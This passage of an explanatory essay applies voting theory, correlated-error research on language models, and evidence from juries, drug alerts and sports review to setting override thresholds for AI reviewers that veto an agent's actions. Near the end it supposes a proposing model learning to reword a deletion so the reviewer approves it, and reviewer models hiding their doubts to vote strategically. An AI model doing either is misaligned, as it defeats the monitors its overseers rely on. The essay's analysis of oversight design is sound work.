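Having the third voter vote every time costs four times as much as calling her only on a split, and the extra 950 votes change nothing because the other two voters have already agreed. The expense makes sense only if her lone objection can stop the action or send it to a panel, as in the German study. That power helps when the first two voters are likely to make the same mistake, as similar AI models may.

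Calling the third voter only on a split takes less time than having her vote on every case if the first two voters disagree on fewer than a fifth of the cases. This break-even point is lower if arbitration takes more people. Hovda and colleagues allow for two or three radiologists conferring for five minutes, so 50 disputes take 625 minutes of radiologist time and the break-even point falls to 8%.

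The rate of disagreement also depends on who the voters are. At the London centre that arbitrates only splits, replacing the second reader with the AI raised the share of women sent to arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4%. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies and concluded that such a replacement may just shift the work to arbitration. A low rate isn't always good, either. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, second readers who could see the first reader's decision seemed to copy some of the recalls, so those cases never reached an arbitrator. The first two readers should therefore vote without seeing each other's decisions.

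Calling the third voter only when the stakes are high saves the most time, but the rules must specify what happens to the other 45 disputes. If the veto stands, some sound actions stay blocked for little benefit. If the action goes ahead, the reviewer becomes an adviser on small matters. That is reasonable if the agent on the server has only proposed moving old files to an archive, since anyone can move them back. The proposer should not decide which cases are small.

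An institution can also assign more reviewers to higher-stakes cases. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,915 women, an AI scored each examination, and one radiologist read those with low or medium scores while two read those with high scores. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on some images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from assigning a second reader to the highest-risk examinations.

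## How can the right threshold be calculated?

The delegates of 1787 had to settle the override threshold by argument because they had no way to calculate it. Economists and voting theorists have since proposed several methods. Some suit decisions in which people want different things, such as how to share out a budget. Others suit decisions in which everyone wants the same thing but nobody is sure of the facts, such as whether any team still needs the old files on the server.

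### The sum of two costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known answer for people who want different things. They imagined someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes she will be on. The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of external costs and decision costs. External costs are what she expects to lose from decisions that others make against her interest. They fall as more people have to agree, and they vanish under unanimity, because she can then veto anything that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number who must agree.

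*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter available on Econlib, explains why decision costs rise so steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs only some of the votes, its supporters can replace a member who asks too much for her vote. If it needs every vote, no member can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the gain.

Suppose a group of nine expects external costs of 16 if five members must agree, 4 if seven must and none if all nine must. Its decision costs at those thresholds are 6, 14 and 60. The totals are 22, 18 and 60, so seven is best. If bad decisions did twenty times as much damage, the totals would be 326, 94 and 60, and unanimity would be best. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that one group should use different rules for different activities. They expected people to want something close to unanimity before a group could take away established property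 rights, and lower thresholds for ordinary public services. Deleting another team's files is closer to taking away property rights.

A weakness of this method is that nobody has measured these curves. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that the single best majority depends on an unstated assumption that the total-cost curve is bowl-shaped. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, replaced the drawn curves with simulated votes. In one simulation, 100 voters came from three groups, one likely to gain from a proposal, one likely to lose and one in between. External costs dropped sharply as the requirement rose from about 45 votes to 55 and were close to zero above that, so raising the threshold from 60 votes to 67 would have added almost no protection.

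Dougherty and colleagues also found that the best rule depends most on how many rounds it takes to draft a proposal that can pass. A high threshold can block a proposal that would benefit everyone if one group consistently misjudges it.

### When should a committee wait for something better?

Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, derive an exact answer for one kind of committee. Its members consider proposals one at a time and can't amend them. If they reject one, they wait for the next, which may be better or worse. Each proposal has a general value that is the same for everyone, plus a personal part that raises it for some members and lowers it for others. A member votes yes if the proposal is worth more to her than she expects to get by waiting.

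The best voting threshold equals the probability that a member gets more than the average from a proposal. When a proposal's general value exactly matches what members expect from waiting, those who get more than the average from it vote yes and the others vote no. If the threshold equals that share, proposals pass whenever they are better than waiting. With a higher threshold, the committee rejects some of these proposals and loses time, while a lower one lets through proposals that are worse than waiting.

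The best share of votes to require is one half if a member's gain from a proposal is as likely to be above the average member's as below it. In an example by Compte and Jehiel, the best proposals are worth 3 to the average member. Very patient members get 3 each if the rule requires half the votes, about 2.7 if it requires two-thirds, and 2 if it requires unanimity. They also get about 2.7 if it requires only one-third, because the committee accepts poor proposals too early. But if proposals typically give 70% of members slightly more than the average and the other 30% far less, the best share is 70%, which gives some protection to the minority with more to lose.

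The result holds for large committees. Unanimity can be best in a small committee whose members are very patient. In the same economists' model of bargaining, it is also best if members can divide the gains as they like, because a proposer who needs every vote must wait until the gains are large enough to satisfy everybody.

The right threshold also depends on the make-up of the body. Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo (2026), in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules*, simulated a parliament of 1,000 members with two parties and a varying number of independents chosen by lot. They scored the parliament by multiplying the share of proposals it passed by the average benefit to society. Higher thresholds passed fewer proposals. When the parties were nearly equal in size, only a simple majority kept the score reliably high, but when one party dominated, a higher threshold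 could raise the score.

In all these models a vote shows what a member wants. But the members of the panel considering the deletion all want to remove useless files and keep needed ones. They disagree only about whether these files are needed, so each vote is evidence on that question.

### Votes as evidence

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out how to combine experts' votes on a yes-or-no question when each expert has a known probability of being right. The best procedure weights each vote according to that probability, adds up the weighted votes and compares the total with a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely each answer was to be right before anyone voted and on what is at stake under each.

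Their theorem implies that, to minimize the expected loss from missed harms and false blocks, the panel should override only if the odds that the action is sound are greater than the loss from a missed harm divided by the loss from a false block. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false block, the odds must be better than 100 to 1.

The calculation starts from the prior odds, the number of sound actions for every harmful one before review. Suppose the reviewer blocks 80% of harmful actions and 0.4% of sound ones, close to the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code. It is then 200 times as likely to block a harmful action as a sound one, so its veto divides the odds by 200. A panel member who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to approve a sound action as a harmful one, so each vote to override multiplies the odds by four and each vote to uphold the veto divides them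 by four.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The panel should override if

ln(prior odds) + *m* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(catch rate/false-alarm rate) > ln(cost of a missed harm/cost of a false block)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *m* is the number of votes to override minus the number to uphold, and *p* is a panel member's accuracy, the probability that she votes correctly. The catch rate and false-alarm rate are the reviewer's.

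The theorem assumes that an expert is equally accurate whichever answer is true, which suits the panel but not a reviewer that leans one way. The term for the veto comes from a more general model in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007), which gives each voter two error rates. For example, a doctor who relies on a test that over-diagnoses a disease is better at spotting sick patients than healthy ones. The paper also proves that the best number of votes to require stays the same if some members vote strategically.

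### A worked example

Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed actions is harmful, that allowing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as blocking a sound one, and that the reviewer and the panel members have the accuracy just described. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer blocks 80 of the 100 harmful ones and about 40 of the 9,900 sound ones. About 67% of the vetoed actions are therefore harmful, and the odds that a vetoed action is sound are about 0.5 to 1.

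The odds rise to about 8 to 1 with two net votes to override, 32 to 1 with three, and 127 to 1 with four. Only the last is better than 100 to 1, so an override needs a margin of four votes, such as 4–0, 5–1, 6–2 or 7–3.

Each term in the formula can be measured in panel votes. The veto is worth 3.8 votes against the action, because 4 to the power of 3.8 is about 200. The low rate of harmful actions is worth 3.3 votes for the action, and the seriousness of a missed harm is worth 3.3 votes against it. These last two cancel almost exactly in this example, so the panel mostly has to outweigh the reviewer's evidence.

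If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer with the same error rates is wrong in a much larger share of its vetoes. About 17% of the vetoed actions are harmful, and a margin of three votes is enough to override a veto. The same reviewer's veto should therefore be easier to override where harm is rare.

The rates should fit the kind of action under review. A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% across all commands might have a rate of 4% on deletions. A veto of a deletion would then divide the odds by 20 instead of 200, and the margin in the first case would fall from four votes to three.

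### Why a margin and not a fraction

A vote to override multiplies the odds by four and a vote to uphold divides them by four, so the two cancel out. A 7–3 vote is therefore exactly as strong as a 4–0 or a 52–48 vote. The fraction of votes needed to override falls as the panel grows, which Nitzan and Paroush prove for any panel of equally skilled members.

| Panel size | Votes needed | Share of the panel | Chance of lifting a false block | Chance of lifting a justified veto |
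|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4–0 | 100% | 41% | 0.16% |
| 6 | 5–1 | 83% | 66% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 6–2 | 75% | 80% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 7–3 | 70% | 88% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 12–8 | 60% | 99% | 0.01% |

A larger panel with the same margin corrects more false blocks and lets fewer harms through. A fixed fraction is too lenient for small panels and too strict for large ones. Under a two-thirds rule, a panel of six could override a veto by 4–2, when the odds that the action was sound are only 8 to 1. A panel of 30 that voted 19–11 against a veto would have to uphold it, although the odds would be more than 30,000 to 1. Debian's three-to-one rule treats 3–1 and 6–2 votes as equal, but if its committee members were 80% accurate, the 6–2 vote would be evidence sixteen times as strong.

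Odd-numbered panels work poorly in this example. Five members can produce a margin of three or five but not four, so the five-member panel on the server would have to be unanimous. Its two-thirds rule, which requires only four votes to one, is too weak. Three members could never override, so there would be no point in asking them.

A margin also lets the panel vote one member at a time and stop when one side is far enough ahead. If members are right 80% of the time, a sound action needs fewer than seven votes on average to gain a lead of four. A harmful action would gain that lead only about once in 256 attempts, however long the voting continued. As in breast screening, members should vote without seeing the earlier votes.

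If members differ in skill, each vote needs its own weight, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the member's probability of being right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. The best member alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority of all five 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. With these weights, the two experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. A member's weight depends only on her own accuracy, so it stays the same when the rest of the panel changes.

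Even weighted votes lose information about confidence, because someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure cast the same vote, as Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014) point out in *When Is Voting Optimal?*. Suppose two members are each 55% sure that the files are rubbish, and a third, who remembers using them last month, is 99% sure that they are not. The vote is 2–1 for deletion. If the members had started with no view either way and judged from separate evidence, multiplying their odds together would give a 98.5% chance that somebody needs the files. Dietrich shows in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that the theory extends to degrees of belief. But people and models would have to state their confidence accurately, and a member who is always 99% sure would dominate the panel.

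### How many objections should it take to block?

The same reasoning can set the number of reviewers who must object before an action stops. Engineers face a similar question in chemical plants, where an automatic system shuts the plant down when sensors detect danger. A missed danger can kill people, but a needless shutdown loses production, and restarting the plant is also risky. One solution is to install three sensors and shut down if any two detect danger, which *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) describes as a common arrangement in the process industry.

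Suppose three independent reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and object to 1% of sound ones.

| Objections needed to block | Harmful actions missed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Two | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

The first and last rows are the strict and loose rules that Sah and Stiglitz compared, with a third reviewer added. Two out of three is better than a single reviewer on both error rates, missing 2.8% instead of 10% and falsely blocking 0.03% instead of 1%. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a two-out-of-three system also tolerates one failure of either kind. If one reviewer objects to everything, an objection from either of the others is enough to block, and if one never objects, both of the others must object.

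The choice between requiring one objection and requiring two depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful action than to block a sound one. Assume again that one action in 100 is harmful and that a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false block. Out of 10,000 actions, a one-objection rule misses 0.1 harmful actions and blocks 294 sound ones, which is as bad as 304 false blocks. A two-objection rule misses 2.8 harmful actions and blocks three sound ones, which is as bad as 283 false blocks. The totals are close because, when one reviewer objects and two approve, the odds are 108 to 1 that the action is sound, which is near the assumed ratio of 100 to 1. If a missed harm is more than 108 times as bad as a false block, one objection should stop the action. Requiring all three reviewers to object would make sense only if a false block were more than eight times as bad as a missed harm.

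### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

All these figures assume that voters err independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, a second vote adds less than the first, and the odds don't multiply as in the formula. Plant engineers have long had this problem, since dirt that clogs one sensor may clog all three. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimates from operating experience how often redundant equipment fails together.

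A small amount of shared failure increases misses most under the strictest rule. Suppose each of the three reviewers still misses 10% of harmful actions, but 2% of harmful actions fool all of them at once. Misses then rise about twentyfold under the one-objection rule, from 0.1% to 2.1%, but only from 2.8% to 3.9% under the two-objection rule.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

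Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* voters have an average correlation of *r*, the voters are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, so four voters count as four. If *r* is 1, they always err together, so four voters count as 4/(1 + 3), or one.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or has no bearing on another, and the majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together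 on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent voters. Changing the prompts or combining the votes in cleverer ways barely helped.

Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer models' errors may be more correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges, which are models that decide which of two answers is better. The errors of ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, making the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges and made the same errors 7.7 times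 as often as chance would predict. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their individual average of 71%.

The effect is large in the worked example, where the panel has voted 4–0 to override and each member is still right 80% of the time.

| Correlation between members' errors | Four votes are worth about | Chance that the action is harmful after a 4–0 vote |
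|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 votes | 0.8% |
| 0.21 (ten small open models) | 2.5 votes | 6% |
| 0.39 (nine models from seven families) | 1.8 votes | 14% |
| 0.56 (three leading models) | 1.5 votes | 20% |
| 1 (four identical voters) | 1 vote | 34% |

At the assumed losses, the panel should override only if the chance of harm is below about 1%, and only the independent panel meets that threshold. Adding members may not help. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent votes, and the example requires 3.8, so even a unanimous vote of any number of such models would not justify lifting the block.

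The table is a rough guide, because an average correlation doesn't capture which mistakes the voters share. For Kohli's unanimous panels, the same shortcut would predict about 84% accuracy, which is too low but much closer to the measured 90.9% than a prediction that assumes independent errors. The experiments also had models judge text, and models that review commands may share more or fewer of their errors.

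Shapley and Grofman suggest treating each group of voters that errs together as one bloc with a single weight, then combining the blocs. Three copies of one model and one person would count as two voters. If the panel uses the same model as the agent, it should probably get very little weight, since it may repeat the mistake that led the agent to propose the deletion.

Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open ones shared few errors, and that a mixed group of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, twice as many as the six leading models alone. However, the mixed group's majority was right less often than that of the three leading models (91.5% versus 93.3%), because the small models were much less accurate.

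By comparison, an administrator who opens the files and is wrong once in 300 such checks would bring the odds to about 148 to 1, enough to lift the block without a panel.

### Values, unknown costs and rare catastrophes

The formula applies only when votes can be right or wrong about a fact. If ten teams agree on what the old files contain but disagree about whether keeping them is worth the storage, *p* is undefined. The threshold should then depend on how much each side stands to gain or lose. If deleting the files would save seven teams an hour each but set three teams back a week each, a seven-to-three vote is a poor reason to delete them.

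People adjust the threshold less than they should when one side cares more than the other. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* reports an experiment in which participants chose voting rules for such cases. They moved the threshold in the right direction but stayed too close to evenly balanced rules, which left minorities with too little protection and the groups worse off overall.

The cost ratio is usually a guess, but the margin is fairly insensitive to errors in it because the formula uses logarithms. If a missed harm were ten times as bad as assumed, the margin in the example would rise from four votes to six. If it were a tenth as bad, the margin would fall to three. Errors in estimating the panel members' accuracy matter at least as much. Members who are right 90% of the time need a margin of three, while those who are right 70% of the time need seven. Estimates based on ordinary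 actions will probably be too high, since the panel sees only actions that one side proposed and the other blocked, and many of these are hard cases.

A false block hurts the agent's user, while a missed harm hurts the other teams, so a ratio set by the user alone would tend to be too low. Choosing the ratio therefore requires a judgment about fairness that the formula can't supply.

The method works least well for rare catastrophes. If a missed harm were a million times as bad as a false block, the example would require a margin of 11 independent votes, which models with correlated errors could never supply. The inputs are also unreliable. A reviewer that misses one catastrophe in ten has a 4% chance of passing 30 tests without a miss, and nobody can be sure that the tests resemble a disaster that has never happened. The whole panel could also overlook the same fatal detail. If the chance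 of that is one in 1,000, the odds that the panel is right can't be much better than 1,000 to 1, however its members vote.

It may then be easier to reduce the harm from a wrong deletion than to collect more votes. If the agent first copies the files to an archive, so that a wrong deletion does about as much harm as a false block, a margin of one vote is enough.

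## How do override rules change what reviewers and proposers do?

The formula in the last section treats the reviewer's error rates and the panel members' accuracy as fixed, but people who know the rule adjust to it. A proposer asks for less if a veto is likely to stand, and a panel member may have reason to vote against her own judgement. A threshold can therefore affect a decision even if the panel never holds an override vote.

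### Bargaining before the veto

Suppose the agent on the server wants to delete all the old files, and the reviewer can only accept its proposal or keep everything. A strict reviewer would ideally delete 25% of the files. It accepts deleting up to 50%, because 50% is no further from its ideal than zero. A moderate reviewer would ideally delete 60%, and accepts deleting all of them, because 100% is closer to its ideal than zero. Cameron and McCarty use the same numbers for a president facing Congress.

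If the agent knows which reviewer it faces, it proposes 50% to the strict one and 100% to the moderate one. Neither casts a veto, but the strict reviewer has still saved half the files. Cameron and McCarty conclude that vetoes should never occur when everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

The override threshold also has an unseen effect on what the agent proposes. Suppose the five panel members would prefer to delete 100%, 70%, 40%, 30% and 10% of the files. The agent has to satisfy either the strict reviewer or enough of the panel to override the veto, and it chooses whichever lets it delete more.

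| Votes needed to override | Largest deletion that enough members accept | What the agent proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% |

The panel does not meet in any of these cases. Under a threshold of three, the reviewer lets the 80% deletion through because the panel would override a veto.

Vetoes occur when the agent is unsure which reviewer it faces. It can safely propose 50% or gamble on 100%, and the gamble is worthwhile if the chance of a strict reviewer is below one half. Sometimes the gamble fails and the reviewer vetoes.

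If the agent can make a second proposal, the moderate reviewer has a reason to bluff. It would accept deleting 100%, but if it vetoes, the agent may mistake it for a strict reviewer and offer 50%, which the moderate reviewer prefers. The agent may also give up, and then nothing is deleted. With these numbers, bluffing is worthwhile if the chance of that is below 60%. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. They expect fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a legislative session, when a veto can no longer lead to a better offer.

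The agent can also learn about the reviewer's preferences from which proposals it refuses. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who can keep making offers but can't commit to future ones. In some outcomes, the reviewer's private knowledge of its own preferences takes away most of the proposer's bargaining power. In others, the proposer does as well as if it could commit, by first making an offer that only the strictest reviewers would accept. For example, the agent might first propose deleting just 15%. A strict reviewer accepts, but a moderate one refuses because it would rather delete everything than so little, so the agent knows to propose 100% next.

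According to Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*, American presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but as many as 20% of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. After a veto, Congress often revised important bills and passed them again, while minor bills were usually abandoned. This is roughly what the theory predicts if a bill with powerful backers is likely to come back.

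Before an election, the opposing party may also provoke a veto by passing a popular bill, so that the president takes the blame for blocking it. Nobody has measured how much the mere threat of a veto moderates legislation because, as Cameron points out, there are no presidents without a veto to compare. The models did poorly when tested against override rates, though Cameron (2012) argues in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions* that the test was flawed. The state budgets compared earlier are better evidence because they show what governors got rather than how often they vetoed.

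### Voting as if the others had already agreed

A threshold can also change how panel members vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if the other eleven have all voted to convict, because otherwise the defendant goes free whatever she does. So she should vote as if the other eleven think the defendant is guilty, and if they have voted honestly, their opinions outweigh her doubts. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen describes a juror who reasons like this as "effectively delegating the group's decision" to the group.

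Suppose half of all defendants are guilty and each of twelve jurors independently reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time. All of them want to convict only if guilt is at least 90% certain. If eleven jurors vote to convict based on their own reading of the evidence and the twelfth thinks the defendant is innocent, the odds of guilt are still about a million to one, so the twelfth should vote to convict too. But if every juror who thought the defendant innocent did this, the votes would carry no information. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent votes to convict 58% of the time in the model's equilibrium, where no juror gains by changing strategy.

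| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 votes, honest voting | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 12 of 12 votes, honest voting | Almost none | 93% |
| 12 of 12 votes, strategic voting | 0.7% | 65% |

If jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule convicts more innocent defendants and acquits more guilty ones than a bare majority does. Adding jurors doesn't help, because each juror with doubts then has more reason to defer to the others. Under unanimity, a jury of six would convict 0.5% of innocent defendants, and a jury of twelve would convict 0.7%.

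*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this in the laboratory. The experimenters picked one of two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with the colours reversed. Each member of a group of three or six privately saw one ball from the jar and then voted on which jar it was. One jar stood for conviction, and choosing it took either a majority or a unanimous vote, depending on the rule being tested.

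Many subjects did vote strategically. Under unanimity, those whose own ball pointed to "innocent" voted to convict about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%, so people responded to group size, but much less than predicted. This weaker response helps explain why, contrary to the theory, groups made fewer false convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. One honest vote to acquit blocks a conviction, and groups of six usually had at least one.

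Later experiments with larger juries, in *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, also found strategic voting, though generally less than predicted. The theory also leaves out discussion, which lets jurors explain their doubts and so reduces their need to guess what the others know. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, and identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity beats every other rule.

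*Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) shows that if members of an override panel share the same aims and every vote counts equally, honest voting is rational only if the threshold is already the best one for honest voters. In the last section's worked example, an override needed a margin of four votes. Requiring unanimity on a panel of four or five therefore gives nobody a reason to vote strategically. If a panel of six must be unanimous, a member who agrees with the veto should reason that her vote matters only if the other five have voted to override. The evidence is then 5–1, a margin of four, so she should vote to override too.

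The effect grows with the size of the panel. If ten members must be unanimous, the model predicts that those who privately agree with the veto will vote against it about a quarter of the time. The panel then lifts 20% of false blocks, compared with 11% under honest voting and 88% under the 7–3 rule. It lifts only about one in 8,500 justified vetoes, but that is over a thousand times as many as honest voters would lift. Strategic voting also makes a 10–0 vote much weaker evidence that the action was sound. The odds are about 840 to 1, compared with about 520,000 to 1 if the votes were honest.

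A threshold that is too low distorts votes in the other direction. If four votes out of six can override, the vote of a member who thinks the files are rubbish matters only when it makes the count 4–2. That margin is too weak to justify an override, so she should vote to uphold. Even with the best threshold, the least skilled members of a panel with mixed skills may sometimes do better to vote against their own opinion, unless the rule gives their votes less weight.

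One remedy is to let members vote no without vetoing. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, tests majority rule with veto power, under which a proposal passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. A member with doubts can vote no and save the veto for when she is sure. This rule did better than unanimity in the experiments, although how the researchers presented it to subjects affected the outcome.

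### Alerts that doctors click past

At the other extreme, an override takes one click. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a new drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes, and usually lets them continue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In a 2003 study of American primary care by Weingart and colleagues, doctors overrode 89% of alerts about serious interactions.

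Many of these overrides are sensible. The patient may have taken both drugs for years, or the doctor may already be monitoring for the side effect. In Weingart's study, reviewers judged more than a third of the alerts invalid. But each irrelevant alert makes the next one easier to ignore. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Visits with many reminders also differ from others in other ways, so repetition may not explain the whole drop.

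An obvious way to stop doctors from clicking through alerts is to make overriding harder. In 2010 Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this approach with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The alerts were for orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both can cause dangerous bleeding. Half the clinicians got a nearly hard stop, an alert they could override only in narrow circumstances. They gave up the order after 57% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 14% (20 of 148) in the control group.

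The researchers nevertheless stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. Those delays followed about 2% of the 194 alerts. The trial was too small to show whether the alert prevented more harm from bleeding than it caused by delaying treatment, and that can't be judged from the doctors' compliance. Some of the 111 abandoned orders may also have been right for the patient.

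A smaller obstacle evidently didn't make clinicians reconsider their orders. In a second trial from the same group, also in 2010, an alert about taking warfarin with common painkillers required clinicians to respond before continuing. They gave up the order after 25% of these alerts and 28% of the ordinary ones.

Later work has not overturned either finding. In 2018 Powers and colleagues reviewed studies of hard stops and found that most reported better prescribing or better outcomes. Some also reported delays to care and doctors avoiding the blocked route. A hard stop therefore suits an alert that is almost always right, such as one for a dose that no patient should receive. If the alert is often wrong, doctors need an override that is quick in an emergency but otherwise takes some effort.

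### What being overruled does to a reviewer

Professional tennis shows how reviewers respond when others can overrule them. From 2006 players could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' first calls in 109 matches where players could not challenge and 589 where they could. The cameras recorded where balls landed in both groups, so the researchers could also count the mistakes that nobody challenged.

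The officials began to call more close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, their rate of wrong "in" calls rose 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, their rate of wrong "out" calls fell 4.1 points.

Officials seem to have preferred wrongly calling a ball "in" to wrongly calling it "out", probably because the first mistake is easier to correct. Reversing a wrong "in" call normally settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

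Umpires did not become careless when their calls could be challenged. Within 100 mm of the line, their overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference small enough to be chance. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the fastest and closest calls, the error rate rose by 7.3 points.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and almost all the matches without it were played before those with it. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments with matches of both kinds, the shift was smaller (10.2 points instead of 14.5, on a measure that combines the two kinds of mistake) and no longer statistically significant. Evidence from within matches supports their interpretation. After a public reversal, officials were less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on their next close calls, and the change was larger after a wrong "out" call. The researchers could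 not separate the effect of embarrassment from the effects of learning or wanting to avoid arguments.

This shift can affect whether a review system is worth buying. Without challenges, about 13.9 of every 100 close calls were wrong. If officials had kept calling as before, corrections were forecast to reduce that to 10.2, and the actual figure was 9.0. But if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times the damage of a wrong "out" call, the system would have been worth less than forecast, even though fewer errors remained.

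Baseball's new challenge system shows a similar pattern. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that umpires moved the edge of the strike zone (the area in which a pitch counts as a strike) inwards, towards the cameras' version. Umpires became no more consistent about where the edge was than the trend of earlier years predicted. For the most common type of fastball, the share of pitches just outside the zone that umpires wrongly called strikes fell from 42% to 25%, while the rate of the opposite mistake stayed at 15%.

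The league also changed its official definition of the zone that season, so challenges may not be the only cause. Umpires' response to single reversals is clearer. After a reversal showed that an umpire's zone was too small, the umpire enlarged it on that side for the rest of the game. By the start of the next game, Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the change, though a small one could have gone undetected in their data.

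### Which effects could appear in AI models?

Some of these effects can arise in any system that has a goal and gets feedback. A proposing model trained on which of its actions get through will learn to propose what the reviewer accepts, as Congress does with a president who can veto its bills. This is good if the model learns to delete fewer files, but less so if it learns to describe the same deletion in words the reviewer tends to approve. With a low override threshold, the model would learn to satisfy the panel more than the reviewer.

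Models rewarded for the panel's final decision, and told that it must be unanimous, could learn to vote strategically by hiding their doubts, while models rewarded for their own accuracy would have no reason to. The simplest precaution is to ask each model only whether the action is sound, and to count the votes in separate code without telling the models the threshold. That works less well with people, who usually know their committee's rules.

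A model has a harder time building a reputation. A reviewer that doesn't remember earlier commands and has no stake in later ones gains nothing by bluffing. That could change if its designers gave it a memory and rewarded it for the outcome of a whole series of negotiations.

A model can learn from data the behavior that fatigue and embarrassment produce in people, without being tired or embarrassed itself. A reviewer model trained to imitate doctors' responses to drug alerts would learn to approve nearly everything, as would one trained on the approvals of users who click through permission prompts.

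The umpires' response probably carries over most directly to AI reviewers, since training is a form of correction. In tennis either player can challenge a call, so officials hear about both kinds of mistake, but an AI agent appeals only when the reviewer blocks it. In the worked example, the reviewer blocks about 40 sound actions out of 10,000 and lets 20 harmful ones through. Appeals could reveal all 40 false blocks but none of the 20 missed harms. A reviewer trained only on its overturned vetoes would therefore learn to object less, and would keep doing so after its false blocks had become rare, unless someone also checked a sample of the actions it had allowed.

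## Must a veto give reasons, and should some vetoes be beyond override?

Override thresholds and appeals apply after a reviewer has cast a veto. An institution can also decide beforehand which objections count as vetoes, either by requiring reviewers to give a reason or by limiting the reasons they may give.

### Apache's rule

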